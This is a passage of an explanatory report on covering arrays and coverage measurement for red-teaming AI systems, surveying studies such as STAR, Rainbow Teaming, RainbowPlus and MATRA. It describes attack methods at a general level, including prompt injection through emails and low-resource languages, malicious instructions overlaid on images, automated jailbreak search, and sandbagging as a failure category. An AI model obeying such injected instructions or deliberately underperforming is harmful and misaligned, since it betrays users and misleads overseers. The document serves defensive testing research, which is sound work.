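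The number of tests depends far more on the number of values per parameter than on the number of parameters. In another of Lei and colleagues' experiments with 4-way combinations, going from five parameters to 15, with five values each, raised the number of tests from 784 to 2,497. With ten parameters, going from five values each to ten raised it from 1,843 to 28,985. The second increase is close to a factor of 16, as expected when the lower bound is v⁴ and the number of values, v, doubles.

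A red team therefore needs few additional tests for an extra parameter but many for a long list of values. If the office assistant's team replaced "another major language" with 20 named languages, the table would have 22 languages and the array would need at least 22 × 4 = 88 tests to cover pairs alone. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei recommend no more than eight to ten values per parameter. To stay within this limit, testers group values they expect to behave alike and try one from each group. The office assistant's team already does this by using one email in French to represent every major language other than English. If the assistant had a weakness that appeared only in Japanese, the team could cover all 89 pairs without finding it.

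### Measuring tests that already exist

A team can also apply the coverage formula to its existing tests after sorting them by the values in the table. Kuhn and colleagues recommend this to organisations that can't easily replace their tests, for instance because a contract or regulator prescribes them. These organisations can then add tests for the missing combinations.

In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn starts with the four tests of yes-or-no parameters that cover 19 of 24 pairs, then adds three tests, one at a time, until every pair is covered. The second added test turns out to be unnecessary, because the third also covers the two pairs that the second added. Six tests would have been enough, compared with five for an array designed from scratch. The office assistant's team could also keep its original four tests, but it would need at least eight more, because covering every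 pair takes at least 12.

Large sets of tests often do well on pairs and worse on bigger combinations. In a table of test sets that engineers designed by conventional methods, NIST reports the following coverage for two spacecraft systems:

| System | Pairs | Triples | 4-way | 5-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94% | 83% | 67% | 54% |
| Spacecraft component control | 96% | 92% | 82% | 66% |

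The NIST poster *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* contrasts 7,489 spacecraft tests with a much weaker set for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection uses a cipher suite, a named combination of algorithms for tasks like encrypting messages and detecting tampering. The open-source test configurations for these suites covered less than half of the pairs and almost none of the triples or 4-way combinations. According to the poster, these gaps could pose a significant residual risk.

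A low percentage of covered pairs can reflect careless testing or a sensible restriction on what people use, and the team has to look at the missing pairs to find out which. Simos, Kleine and colleagues (2016) measured coverage in lists of cipher suites specified by organisations such as Mozilla and the US National Security Agency. In one set of suites, according to a longer version of the poster, the only missing pairs were a 256-bit key with the SHA-256 algorithm and a 128-bit key with SHA-384. That looks like a deliberate choice to match longer keys with longer hashes.

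### What the 12 tests guarantee

If the office assistant's team runs the whole array, it can say with certainty that it has tried each of the 89 listed pairs at least once, because this follows from the table and the list of tests. But the array leaves out many larger combinations. The scammer's attack from the start, "outsider, email, steal data, English, single turn", isn't among the 12 tests, although all ten of its pairs are. For example, an outsider uses email in test 5, someone tries to steal data by email in test 6, and an outsider tries to steal data in test 8. No test has an outsider trying to steal data by email, which is one of the 144 triples that the array doesn't cover.

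Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, used covering arrays to choose traffic scenarios for a simulated self-driving car. They warn that an array covering every combination of values for any t parameters can miss a fault that depends on more than t, and note that testers usually combine the arrays with other techniques such as random testing. Software testers accept this risk because most of the failures they have studied depended on only a few parameters.

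The array also gives the team little evidence about each pair, since 63 of the 89 appear in only one test and a language model may respond differently the next time. Repeating the tests would add evidence without changing the coverage.

Someone also has to decide whether each attack worked. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this the test oracle problem and point out that 1,000 test inputs are little help to a tester who doesn't know what the system should do with each one. For the office assistant, the team can detect stolen data fairly easily by planting a fake password and searching the replies for it. To detect harmful content, the team needs a rule about what counts as harmful, and two reviewers may interpret that rule differently. The coverage figure is the same whichever reviewer is right, so it can't show on its own whether the assistant is safe.

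## How are such tables used to red-team AI systems?

AI red teams rarely build covering arrays, but many describe attacks with parameters. Some use the parameters to organise people's work, and others to direct an automated search. Researchers who study agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act over several steps, also sort known threats by parameters. Depending on the table, a filled cell can mean a successful attack, an attempted one, or a threat that somebody has only described.

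### Planning and recording human attacks

Microsoft's template is the loosest of these tables. It covers the system, actor, tactics and techniques, weakness and impact. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as getting past a defence, and a technique is a method of completing that stage. Where possible, the company's AI red team matches both to catalogues kept by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. The team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024.

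Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend filling in the impact first. The team asks what harm a product could do where people actually use it, then works backwards to the routes an attacker could take. The team also skips attacks that only work on more capable models. A small model that can't decode a certain text encoding won't follow instructions hidden in it, so testing that attack would probably waste time. This is an empirical constraint of the kind Ritchey describes, and it no longer holds when a more capable model replaces the small one.

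An attack in this template can have several techniques, weaknesses and impacts. In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn about a system's internal functions. It then used a different kind of injection to produce a script, and ran the script to take private data. The office assistant's table has no configuration for such a sequence, because each configuration has one language and one entry point. The assistant's team could test the stages separately, but that wouldn't show whether they work in sequence.

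The medium of an attack, which the office assistant's table omits, can affect whether it succeeds. In another case, a model that reads both images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when the team laid the malicious instructions over an image.

Microsoft's template helps a team describe each attack fully. It gives examples for each part but no closed list of values, so there is no total from which to calculate a coverage percentage.

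### Random instructions for 225 people

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, chose most of the values before the attacks began. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary language model. For each conversation, a program wrote the instructions by filling a template with random values for up to five parameters:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Rule to break | a rule from the developer's content safety policy |
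| Intensity of the attack | low, medium, high |
| Use case | for example information search or entertainment |
| Topic | the red teamer's own choice |
| Group to target | a race, a gender or a combination, only for hate speech and stereotypes |

Random choice covers pairs less efficiently than a designed array. If the office assistant's team drew 12 configurations at random, it would cover about 66 of the 89 pairs on average, while the 12-test array covers all 89. But with 80 random tests, the team would have a better than 95% chance of covering every pair. A project with thousands of conversations therefore loses little by choosing at random, and the repetition helps testers estimate how often an attack works.

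Weidinger and colleagues point out that getting a reliable result for every combination of two parameters takes a sample proportional to the number of values of one parameter multiplied by the number of values of the other. The office assistant has 12 combinations of attacker and entry point, so 50 attempts at each would take 600 tests.

Weidinger and colleagues first measured coverage by the range of topics. They placed conversations from four sources on one map, with similar conversations close together, and divided the map into 20 clusters. The sources were their own project, two earlier red-teaming datasets (one from Anthropic and one from the hacker conference DEF CON), and real conversations that users had flagged. They claim "improved coverage of the risk surface" in the paper's abstract, but only "similar coverage" to the other approaches in the map's caption.

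The published counts support the weaker claim. The three largest clusters hold 56% of the new conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic's dataset and 43% for DEF CON's. Those clusters in the new set are about gender bias, racism and medicine, as the instructions intended. The parameters therefore let the researchers choose where to direct the attacks, which is useful but doesn't spread the attacks more widely. Instructions can also draw attention away from whatever they leave out. For example, 30% of the flagged real conversations were in a cluster about advice and recommendations, but only 1.3% of the new ones were.

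The second measure was how evenly the attacks were spread over combinations of race and gender. The spread was fairly even except for three labels ("non-binary", "Asian and male" and "Hispanic and male") for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough participants. They also found signs of an interaction failure, since the model was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some combinations than race and gender separately would predict.

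Whether a conversation counted as a failure depended partly on who judged it. Two people rated each conversation, and a third joined if they disagreed strongly. For hate speech, raters who belonged to the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A team that reports results for each cell should therefore also report who judged them.

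### One prompt per cell

Automated search can fill a table with much less human work. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning or self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds at most one prompt. One language model is the target, a second rewrites prompts, and a third judges the target's responses. The search repeats these steps:

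1. Pick a prompt from the grid and a cell for its new version, favouring cells where the current prompt works poorly.
2. Rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, then its attack style.
3. Discard the new version if it is too similar to the old one.
4. Send it to the target.
5. If the cell is empty, store the new prompt there. Otherwise, have the judge compare the target's responses to the new prompt and the stored one, and keep the prompt that led to the more unsafe response.

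The search reuses prompts from other cells because an attack that works for one kind of harm often works for another after small changes. After 2,000 rounds against each of two Llama models from Meta, each grid held 100 prompts, and about 92% of the prompts worked.

A filled cell doesn't prove that the target is vulnerable there, because the program stores the first prompt that reaches an empty cell whether or not it works. In about eight of the 100 cells, the final prompt still failed. The success rate also depends on the judge. In a separate test on cybersecurity, an automated evaluator rated every prompt in the grid a success, while human experts put the rate between 80% and 94%, depending on the target.

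Filling 100 cells also does not prove that the search found 100 different attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues note that their categories are not mutually exclusive, so nearly the same prompt can fill several cells. When they removed the similarity check in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the attacks became less varied, with a measure of the overlap between prompts rising from 0.42 to 0.79.

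An empty cell proves even less, only that the search never stored a prompt there. In a test with trivia questions, the full method filled 97% of the cells, while a version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90%. Both versions had the same target, so most of the second version's empty cells came from how it searched.

A failed attack doesn't show that a cell is safe either. Samvelyan and colleagues trained one of the Llama models to refuse prompts from 12 finished grids, then tried 300 prompts from three other grids. The success rate was 92% before the training and 0.3% after it. But when they ran a fresh search against the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts worked. Replaying only the old attacks would have made the model look nearly safe.

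With only two parameters, each cell is both a pair of values and a whole configuration, so a full grid covers all of both, but it doesn't cover variation in any other parameter. If the office assistant's team built a grid of entry points by aims, it would have 12 cells, including one for "email" with "steal data". The single prompt in that cell would represent only one of the 18 configurations that share the pair, and the search would leave the attacker, language and length to chance. Samvelyan and colleagues also concede that their parameters and categories are fixed in advance, and suggest that future versions could discover new ones.

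### More prompts per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps the same two dimensions but lets a cell hold many prompts. A judge estimates the probability that each response is unsafe, and the program adds every new prompt whose score exceeds 0.6. Against Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral, RainbowPlus produced 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for the older method.

An added prompt now means the judge rated the attack likely to succeed, which is stronger evidence than a filled cell in the original grid. Developers can also learn more from the additional prompts about how a weakness can show up. But these prompts don't add any risk categories or attack styles, so the table covers no more kinds of threat than before.

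The comparison between the two methods also shows that failed attacks can be misleading. In one test against Google's Gemma 2, only 2.84% of the older method's prompts worked. When Dang and colleagues took the highest-scoring prompt from each cell of their own grid, 89.04% worked. A team that had run only the older search could have concluded that the model resisted almost everything.

### Coverage as a requirement

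Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, make coverage part of the search's objective. Their table has one parameter, the type of failure, with six values. These include leaking data, misusing tools and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. For a set of prompts A, they define coverage as

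C(A) = (number of categories in which some prompt in A scores above the detection threshold) / 6

The search looks for high-scoring prompts, subject to a limit on their number, a minimum diversity and a coverage of at least 0.8 (at least five of the six categories). The main target was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Method | Vulnerabilities found | Categories with at least one |
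|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| Same method without the coverage requirement | 44 | 2 of 6 |
| Human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Ready-made attack templates | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 23 | 6 of 6 |

The human experts found about a quarter as many vulnerabilities as the search without the coverage requirement, but in more than twice as many categories. A high number of findings is therefore poor evidence of breadth. The coverage score also has limits, because the attack templates got the maximum score with 18 findings, only one of which was in the category of manipulated reasoning.

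The coverage requirement also seems to guide the search without being strictly enforced. When Wei and colleagues dropped only the diversity requirement, the search ended with findings in four of six categories (about 0.67), below the minimum of 0.8.

Like *AutoPI*'s measure, the score counts only successful attacks, so a neglected category and a well-defended one both score zero. To tell them apart, a team would have to report how many attempts it made in each category.

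### Sorting threats to agents

Taxonomies of threats to agents usually start from known attacks instead of combining lists of values. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and sorted the threats into 32 families, using four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | the part of the system affected | memory, tools, planning |
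| Boundary | where the attack enters or spreads | between user and agent, between two agents |
| Property | what the attack violates | confidentiality, availability |
| Architecture | the kind of system in which researchers have tested it | single agent, chain of agents |

The lists contain eight surfaces, seven boundaries, eight properties and five identifiable architectures. Baek and colleagues give each family as many labels as it needs in every dimension, because one attack can enter through a tool, alter the agent's memory and later cause a leak. They don't construct the 2,240 configurations that choosing one of each would give.

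Baek and colleagues warn that the labels in a row need not have occurred together in any one experiment. For instance, the family of attacks that subvert an agent's reasoning is labelled with one surface, three boundaries, two properties and three architectures, which could combine in 18 ways. Three experiments could supply all of these labels, just as the office assistant's first four tests included all 15 of its values. Baek and colleagues add that a missing architecture label doesn't mean the threat can't arise there, so readers shouldn't assume that an untested architecture is safe.

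They also examined 22 studies that had run attacks and released materials such as code or prompts. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety rules), poisoned memories or attacks through tools. Few concerned human oversight or harm that carries over between sessions. Baek and colleagues note that these findings describe only the studies they selected, since others may exist without public materials.

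An architecture tested against one threat can give different results against another. Chains of agents did particularly badly in AiTM, a study of attacks on the messages between agents. In MAMA, a study of leaked personal data, chains generally leaked less than most other arrangements. These results are compatible because the two studies gave the attacker different powers and measured different harms. Neither result shows that chains are safe or unsafe in general.

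*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) begins with a particular system instead. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, used by an imaginary developer who runs a booking website. The assistant reads customers' emails, runs commands and has access to the customer database. The analysts list seven assets and ask how bad a loss of each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability would be, whether through attack or accident.

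This gives 21 pairs of asset and property, of which the published table rates 12. The analysts turn these ratings into nine scenarios, such as the theft of customers' records. The scenarios cover 10 of the 12 rated pairs. One of the two left out is tampering with the developer's files, which the table rates as high impact when an attacker does it. Readers can spot this gap only because both the table and the list of scenarios are public.

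For each scenario, the analysts draw an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a harmful outcome into the steps needed to reach it. An attacker who wants the customer records has to both manipulate the model and get the data out. Under each objective, the tree lists techniques and the specific routes they could take in this system. The analysts leave out routes that make no sense for the scenario, much as a group does in a cross-consistency assessment. They then rate the easiest route to each objective and take the lower of the two ratings, because the attacker must achieve both objectives.

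The tree can show why a defence fails. Isolating the assistant's command tools from the network leaves the risk to customer records at "very high", because the assistant can still send data out in its messages. Restricting who can receive its emails and cleaning the links in its replies would lower the rating to "moderate". All of these ratings are expert judgments rather than test results, so even a complete tree would only be a plan for testing. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted.

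Their method also includes accidents, such as an assistant that misunderstands a routine request and cancels paid bookings. The office assistant's table cannot represent such a case because every configuration includes a harmful aim.

### Values, pairs or configurations?

The seven approaches differ in what they combine, what they count as covered and whether one attack can belong in several places.

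| Work | What it combines | What fills a cell | Level of coverage | Exclusive cells? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | actor, techniques, weakness, impact | a described attack | whole attacks, with no total | no |
| Weidinger and colleagues | up to five parameters | a conversation following random instructions | a sample of configurations, with an even spread over race and gender | in the instructions, but a conversation can break other rules |
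| Samvelyan and colleagues | risk category, attack style | any stored prompt | pairs, which are also whole configurations | no |
| Dang and colleagues | risk category, attack style | prompts that the judge scores as unsafe | pairs, which are also whole configurations | probably not |
| Wei and colleagues | six types of failure | at least one successful attack | values | no |
| Baek and colleagues | surface, boundary, property, architecture | labels from published studies | values | no |
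| Van hamme and colleagues | asset, property, source of the threat | an expert rating | pairs of asset and property, then feasible routes | yes, but one scenario can span two |

Samvelyan and colleagues report one t-way figure, for their trivia questions. They filled 97% of the cells in a grid with three parameters (topic, question word and length), so the figure is a share of triples, but each triple in that grid is also a whole configuration. None of the seven gives the share of pairs or triples covered within larger configurations, which is the coverage that covering arrays guarantee. A search in October 2026 found no other AI red team that had published such a figure for its own work, though one may exist. The closest result is Chang and colleagues' count of pairs, but they were auditing other people's benchmarks.

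Covering arrays are more common in related research on how well models handle altered inputs. According to *TestifAI* (2026), earlier studies of image and other deep-learning models combined alterations in pairs to produce varied tests, but did not try to predict how the alterations affect each other.

*M³-Test* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images, highlights a choice that red teams would also face in defining parameters. Suppose a tester can alter the image in five ways at three strengths, and the question in five ways at three strengths. If "image version" and "question version" are two parameters with 15 values each, covering every pair takes 15 × 15 = 225 tests. If the type and strength of each alteration are separate parameters, there are four, two with five values and two with three, and covering every pair takes at least 5 × 5 = 25 tests. Both sets of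 tests would have 100% pair coverage, but the smaller one would omit most combinations of image version and question version. A pair coverage figure therefore means little unless the team also publishes its parameters.

*M³-Test* evaluates a set of tests by the failures it reveals as well as by its coverage. One reason comes from research on neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's internal units that a set of tests activates. Later research found that raising this share doesn't always help testers find more defects.

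A red team can combine systematic coverage with a search for strong attacks. For their simulated self-driving car, Tuncali and colleagues used a covering array for settings with a few discrete options, then ran an automated search for failures over the continuous ones. The office assistant's team could similarly search for an effective prompt within each of the 12 configurations in its array. It would then have tried all 89 pairs, with less risk that a cell looked safe only because its one prompt was weak.

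## Is it enough to test small combinations?

The argument for covering arrays assumes that each failure of a system happens whenever some set of at most t values occurs together. An array of strength t contains every such set, so running the whole array would trigger every failure. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues gave the example of a microwave oven that fails at high power with the timer at 20 minutes. This interaction failure involves two values, so any array that covers all pairs of settings will expose it.

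The argument is valid, but its guarantee depends on whether real failures involve so few values. Suppose the office assistant obeys instructions in any email written in a language with little training data. Test 4 of the 12-test array combines email with such a language, so it would expose the weakness. If the assistant obeys these emails only when they ask for data, it passes test 4, whose aim is an unauthorised action. This failure depends on three values, and the array covers only 117 of the 261 possible triples.

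### Failure records from ordinary software

Nobody can know in advance how many values must combine to trigger a system's failures. Kuhn and colleagues admit this and suggest looking at failure records from similar systems. If no failure in the long history of some class of software has ever required a combination of more than four values, testers could cover all combinations of five to leave a margin.

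Two of the three authors, Wallace and Kuhn, had already reviewed 15 years of US medical device recalls. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 109 had enough detail to show how many conditions the failure needed. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of these. Three needed more than two conditions, with a maximum of four. Kuhn and a colleague had also read bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, where more than 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions. The 2004 paper added 329 error reports from a NASA system that stores and analyses scientific data, and found that no failure in any of the software reviewed needed more than six conditions.

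The records behind this pattern have gaps. The recall data confirm that pairs would have been enough for only 106 of the 342 devices (31%). Another 233 recalls may have followed the same pattern, but a failure that needs many conditions is hard to reproduce, so its report is more likely to lack details. The browser and server figures may err the other way. When a report didn't make clear whether a condition mattered, the researchers assumed it did, so some failures that seem to need six conditions may need fewer.

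Testing pairs also found a much smaller share of the bugs in some software. The Remote Agent, which planned a NASA spacecraft's operations without human help, is the closest thing in these records to an AI agent. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of two kinds of bug in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

Even 97% gives only weak assurance, because the argument requires every failure to depend on no more than two values. If a program has 20 independent faults, each with a 97% chance of meeting that requirement, testing pairs has only a 54% chance of exposing them all.

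The larger problem for a red team is that these records mostly describe accidents. A failure that needs seven unusual conditions may never occur in ordinary use, so it may never enter a database. But an attacker can look for those conditions and supply them all at once.

### What NIST promises now

On an earlier NIST web page, Kuhn called the evidence from six studies "certainly not conclusive", though he thought that testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations would probably detect nearly all faults. NIST uses more confident wording in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page last updated in June 2024. It now calls the pattern the "interaction rule" and says that testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations gives "very strong assurance". But it also warns that testing pairs is not enough and that no method guarantees finding every defect.

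An array can also catch failures that need more values than its strength, because each test contains bigger combinations too. *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2014) describes a set of tests that covered all 5-way combinations of a program's inputs and detected every fault researchers had planted, including some that needed nine values. How often this happens depends on how many faults of each size there are, which nobody knows. As an illustration, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suppose that 60% of faults need one value, 25% need two, 10% need three and 5% need four.

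With that assumption, the office assistant's team could turn its coverage figures into a detection rate. The table has 378 4-way combinations, of which the 12-test array covers 60 and the four earlier tests cover 20. Suppose that every combination of a given size is equally likely to be the faulty one and that a faulty combination fails every time. The array would then expose all the failures of one or two values, 45% of those that need three and 16% of those that need four. The second row of this table repeats the calculation with larger failures:

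| Share of failures that need 1, 2, 3 and 4 values | Exposed by the four earlier tests | Exposed by the 12-test array |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 25%, 10%, 5% | 73% | 90% |
| 20%, 20%, 30%, 30% | 35% | 58% |

Both rows use the same array, which covers all 89 pairs. It exposes nine failures in ten or six in ten, depending on the distribution. The team would have to guess that distribution, because no one has compiled a history of language model failures like the one for medical recalls.

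### What changes with a language model?

Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to software whose variables take a small number of discrete values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Language models meet neither condition, and their random outputs are a third problem.

Testers usually get around the first limit by trying one value from each group of values they expect the system to treat alike. This is often reasonable for numbers, since a program may only check whether a number exceeds some threshold, but much less reasonable for text, because nobody knows which emails a model treats alike.

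Long conversations fall outside the second limit. Kuhn and colleagues warn that covering arrays may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, and mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, whose critical processes deadlocked after a complex series of events. The office assistant's table records a whole conversation only as "many turns". A planted document might do harm only if the assistant reads it before a certain request, but reading it before or after that request counts as the same configuration.

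The last step of the argument is that running a combination triggers its failure. Random outputs weaken this step because the assistant can receive the right combination and still refuse.

There is also less reason to expect a language model's failures to depend on only a few values. In NIST's example of a two-value fault, a program fails when the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2. A programmer could easily write such a condition by mistake, but people rarely write conditions with seven variables. The conditions inside a language model result from training instead of being written by a person, and each word of a prompt can affect the answer.

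Counting the factors in an AI failure is difficult too. Slides from NIST (2023) count them for self-driving cars. In one three-factor case, the sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the angle of the car, the rain and the direction of the sun. But that count includes only the factors that somebody noticed and wrote down. The car's vision software may have failed only because the road also had a particular surface or worn paint.

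How often each combination appears in the training data can also matter. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, a pilot study by Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), found that when some combinations were more common than others, the imbalance could make performance better or worse. Standard ways of ranking a model's inputs by importance didn't predict the imbalance's effect, and adding more data didn't necessarily fix it. A table of threats doesn't include how often the model saw each combination in training.

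NIST's work on AI has a more modest aim than its advice on ordinary software. *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a NIST project page updated in July 2025, describes joint work with Virginia Tech on systems such as self-driving cars. The goal is to measure whether the test conditions adequately cover those the system will meet in the real world. A team can do this without knowing how many factors must combine to cause a failure, but without that knowledge it can't conclude that its tests would have exposed nearly every failure.

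### Four hundred changes to one question

To test the premise directly, researchers need to run every combination and check which failures a smaller set of tests would have missed. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for models that answer questions about pictures.

They took 1,500 questions and changed the picture, the wording or both. They used five types of change for the picture (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and five for the wording (typing errors, neighbouring keys, letter confusions that scanners make, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters). Each type had four strengths, which gave 20 versions of each picture and 20 of each question. That made 40 tests with a single change and 20 × 20 = 400 with a joint change, plus the original. Four open models with between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters answered everything, producing about 2.6 million responses. Two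 people checked 300 of the altered questions and found that all kept their meaning.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba, correctly answered "Black" to a question about a slightly blurred picture. It also answered correctly when the picture was sharp and the question contained a few scanner errors. With both the blur and the errors, it answered "Brown".

Wan and Wang then selected the questions that each model answered correctly in their original form and in all 40 single-change tests. An engineer might reasonably have called those questions safe.

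| Model | Questions that passed every single change | Failed under at least one joint change | Share of joint tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 29% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 26% | 0.42% |

The last two columns are consistent because the failures were spread thinly across many questions. For Qwen2.5-VL, 1,111 of 216,000 joint tests failed, and they involved 155 questions. On average, the model failed about seven of the 400 joint tests for each affected question. Reporting only the failure rate would make the model look almost perfect, even though more than a quarter of the questions that had passed every single-change test failed under at least one combination.

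The failures also weren't just noise. The models always output the most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness. When Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of previously passing tests failed. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, where a single grading error would change the result. They judged 57 (80%) to be valid.

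### Which 25 tests find the most failures?

Wan and Wang had all 400 results for each question, so they could compare ways of choosing a few joint tests. One was a covering array with four parameters: the type and strength of the picture change, and the type and strength of the question change. They built 64 such arrays of 25 tests each and averaged the results. The other methods also got 25 tests per question, and all of them skipped any change that left the input identical to one already tried.

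| How the 25 tests were chosen | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Affected questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

The arrays beat random choice, but even the best of the 64 did slightly worse than the simple rule of trying the strongest changes first. For the learned order, Wan and Wang started with the joint changes that had most often made the other three models fail on different pictures.

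A test set with low pair coverage found more failures than arrays that covered every pair. The four parameters have 121 pairs of values. The set's 25 tests combine each type of picture change with each type of question change, all at full strength, and cover only 46 of those pairs, or 38%. The set found 59% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 63% for Qwen3-VL, compared with 53% and 57% for the arrays.

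Testing only full-strength changes isn't a safe substitute for testing the full set either. Among the questions that passed all 25 full-strength tests, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL still failed under some other joint change. One reason is that a stronger change doesn't contain the weaker one. Typing errors can fall on different letters at a higher strength, so a model may handle the heavily damaged question but fail on the lightly damaged one.

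The table leaves out the 327,000 to 420,000 queries it took to collect the other models' results, so the learned order makes sense mainly for a team that already has those results. A red team that keeps complete records of its attacks on one model could use them in the same way to decide what to try first on the next. The experiment doesn't show whether attacks carry over between models as well as these distortions do.

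### A pair in one table, four values in another

The covering arrays included every pair of values in at least one test, as guaranteed. The failures they missed required a combination of three or more values.

In the example with the black object, the trigger was blur at strength 1 with scanner errors at strength 2, which is a combination of four values in the arrays. Each array pairs blur with scanner errors only once, at one of the 16 possible combinations of strengths. Only four of the 16 made the model fail on this question, so an array could easily include one of the other 12.

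If the only parameters were the version of the picture and the version of the question, the trigger would be a pair. An array that covered all pairs would certainly include it, but would need all 400 tests. The two tables describe the same model and the same failure in different ways.

The size of a failure therefore depends partly on the table, and a rule such as "no failure needs more than six values" means little until someone chooses the parameters. Suppose the office assistant's team merged attacker and entry point into one parameter with 12 values, one of which is "outsider by email". The scammer's triple of outsider, email and stolen data would become a pair. The team's 12 tests would no longer cover all pairs, because combining 12 values with three aims takes at least 36 tests. That is also the minimum for covering all triples in the original table.

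A team can therefore make pair coverage easier to achieve by splitting parameters into smaller ones, without making the system safer. Splitting often makes sense because it reduces the work and makes gaps easier to describe. But the team should first ask which values it expects to act together, as the type and strength of a distortion do.

The percentages are weak evidence about attacks on the strongest current systems. All four models are small, and the changes were ordinary distortions, not ones designed to deceive a model. The failures were wrong answers, and the automatic grader was itself a Qwen model. Larger models might fail on fewer questions, while a deliberate attacker might find combinations that these distortions never produce. But the point about parameters is arithmetic, so it applies to a model of any size.

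### Averages hide rare failures

Testing small combinations works much better for predicting a model's average performance. In *TestifAI*, Arif and colleagues used tests with one or two changes to estimate how often a model would be right under three or four, on four image tasks and one language task.

Three changes, such as blur, contrast and scale, each either absent or at one of five strengths, give 216 tests. Of these, 91 involve at most two changes and 125 involve all three. If the changes acted independently, the results of those 125 tests could be predicted by multiplying the separate effects. A model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers correct under the three changes separately would keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. Since changes often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a second model on the results of the 91 tests and had it predict the other 125.

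Their average estimates were off by less than 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model under test. The errors were larger where all the changes were strong, reaching about 11 percentage points in the worst case. Arif and colleagues acknowledge the method can go wrong when three or more changes interact in ways that don't show up in pairs, and suggest running a few of the larger tests to reduce the error. They also say the method doesn't apply to attacks that can't be divided into meaningful levels, such as those that use a model's gradients to calculate a harmful change.

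This success doesn't contradict Wan and Wang's results. In their tests, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 71.5% of the original questions and 69.4% of those with a single change. If changes to the picture and the wording affected the model independently, its accuracy under joint changes would be about 67.3%, which matches the measured figure. These averages give no sign of an interaction, yet 155 of the 540 questions that passed every single-change test failed under some joint change.

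A method that estimates averages to within a few percentage points can't detect failures that occur in half a percent of tests. The average may matter most to someone choosing between two vision models for a car, but a red team usually cares more about rare failures, because an attacker who finds one can use it again.

### Coverage inside the model

Some researchers try to avoid choosing parameters by measuring what happens inside the model. The basic measure, neuron coverage, counts the internal units that a set of tests activates, much as software testers check that their tests have run every line of a program. One can also count combinations of units, but a million units form about 500 billion pairs, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of these methods, warns that the amount of computation can become very high for large models.

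In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven such measures on language models. Most reflected how varied a set of tests was. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, so the measures mostly responded to novelty. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests increased the number of successful attacks by less than 5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that the measures are "largely a placebo" for finding such errors.

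Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, agree that counting individual neurons works badly but think better units can fix this. They give the model 100 harmful prompts and extract 64 directions, the patterns of internal activity that vary most across those prompts. They then count how many of these directions a set of tests activates, and how many of the 2,016 pairs it activates together.

In the main comparison, harmless requests were added to a set of harmful ones, which shouldn't improve a safety test. Across three models with about 7 billion parameters, the neuron coverage measures rose by an average of 22% on one benchmark and 43% on another, while the new RACC measures rose by only 0.8% and 2.7%. A team that relied on neuron coverage could therefore raise its score by adding harmless requests.

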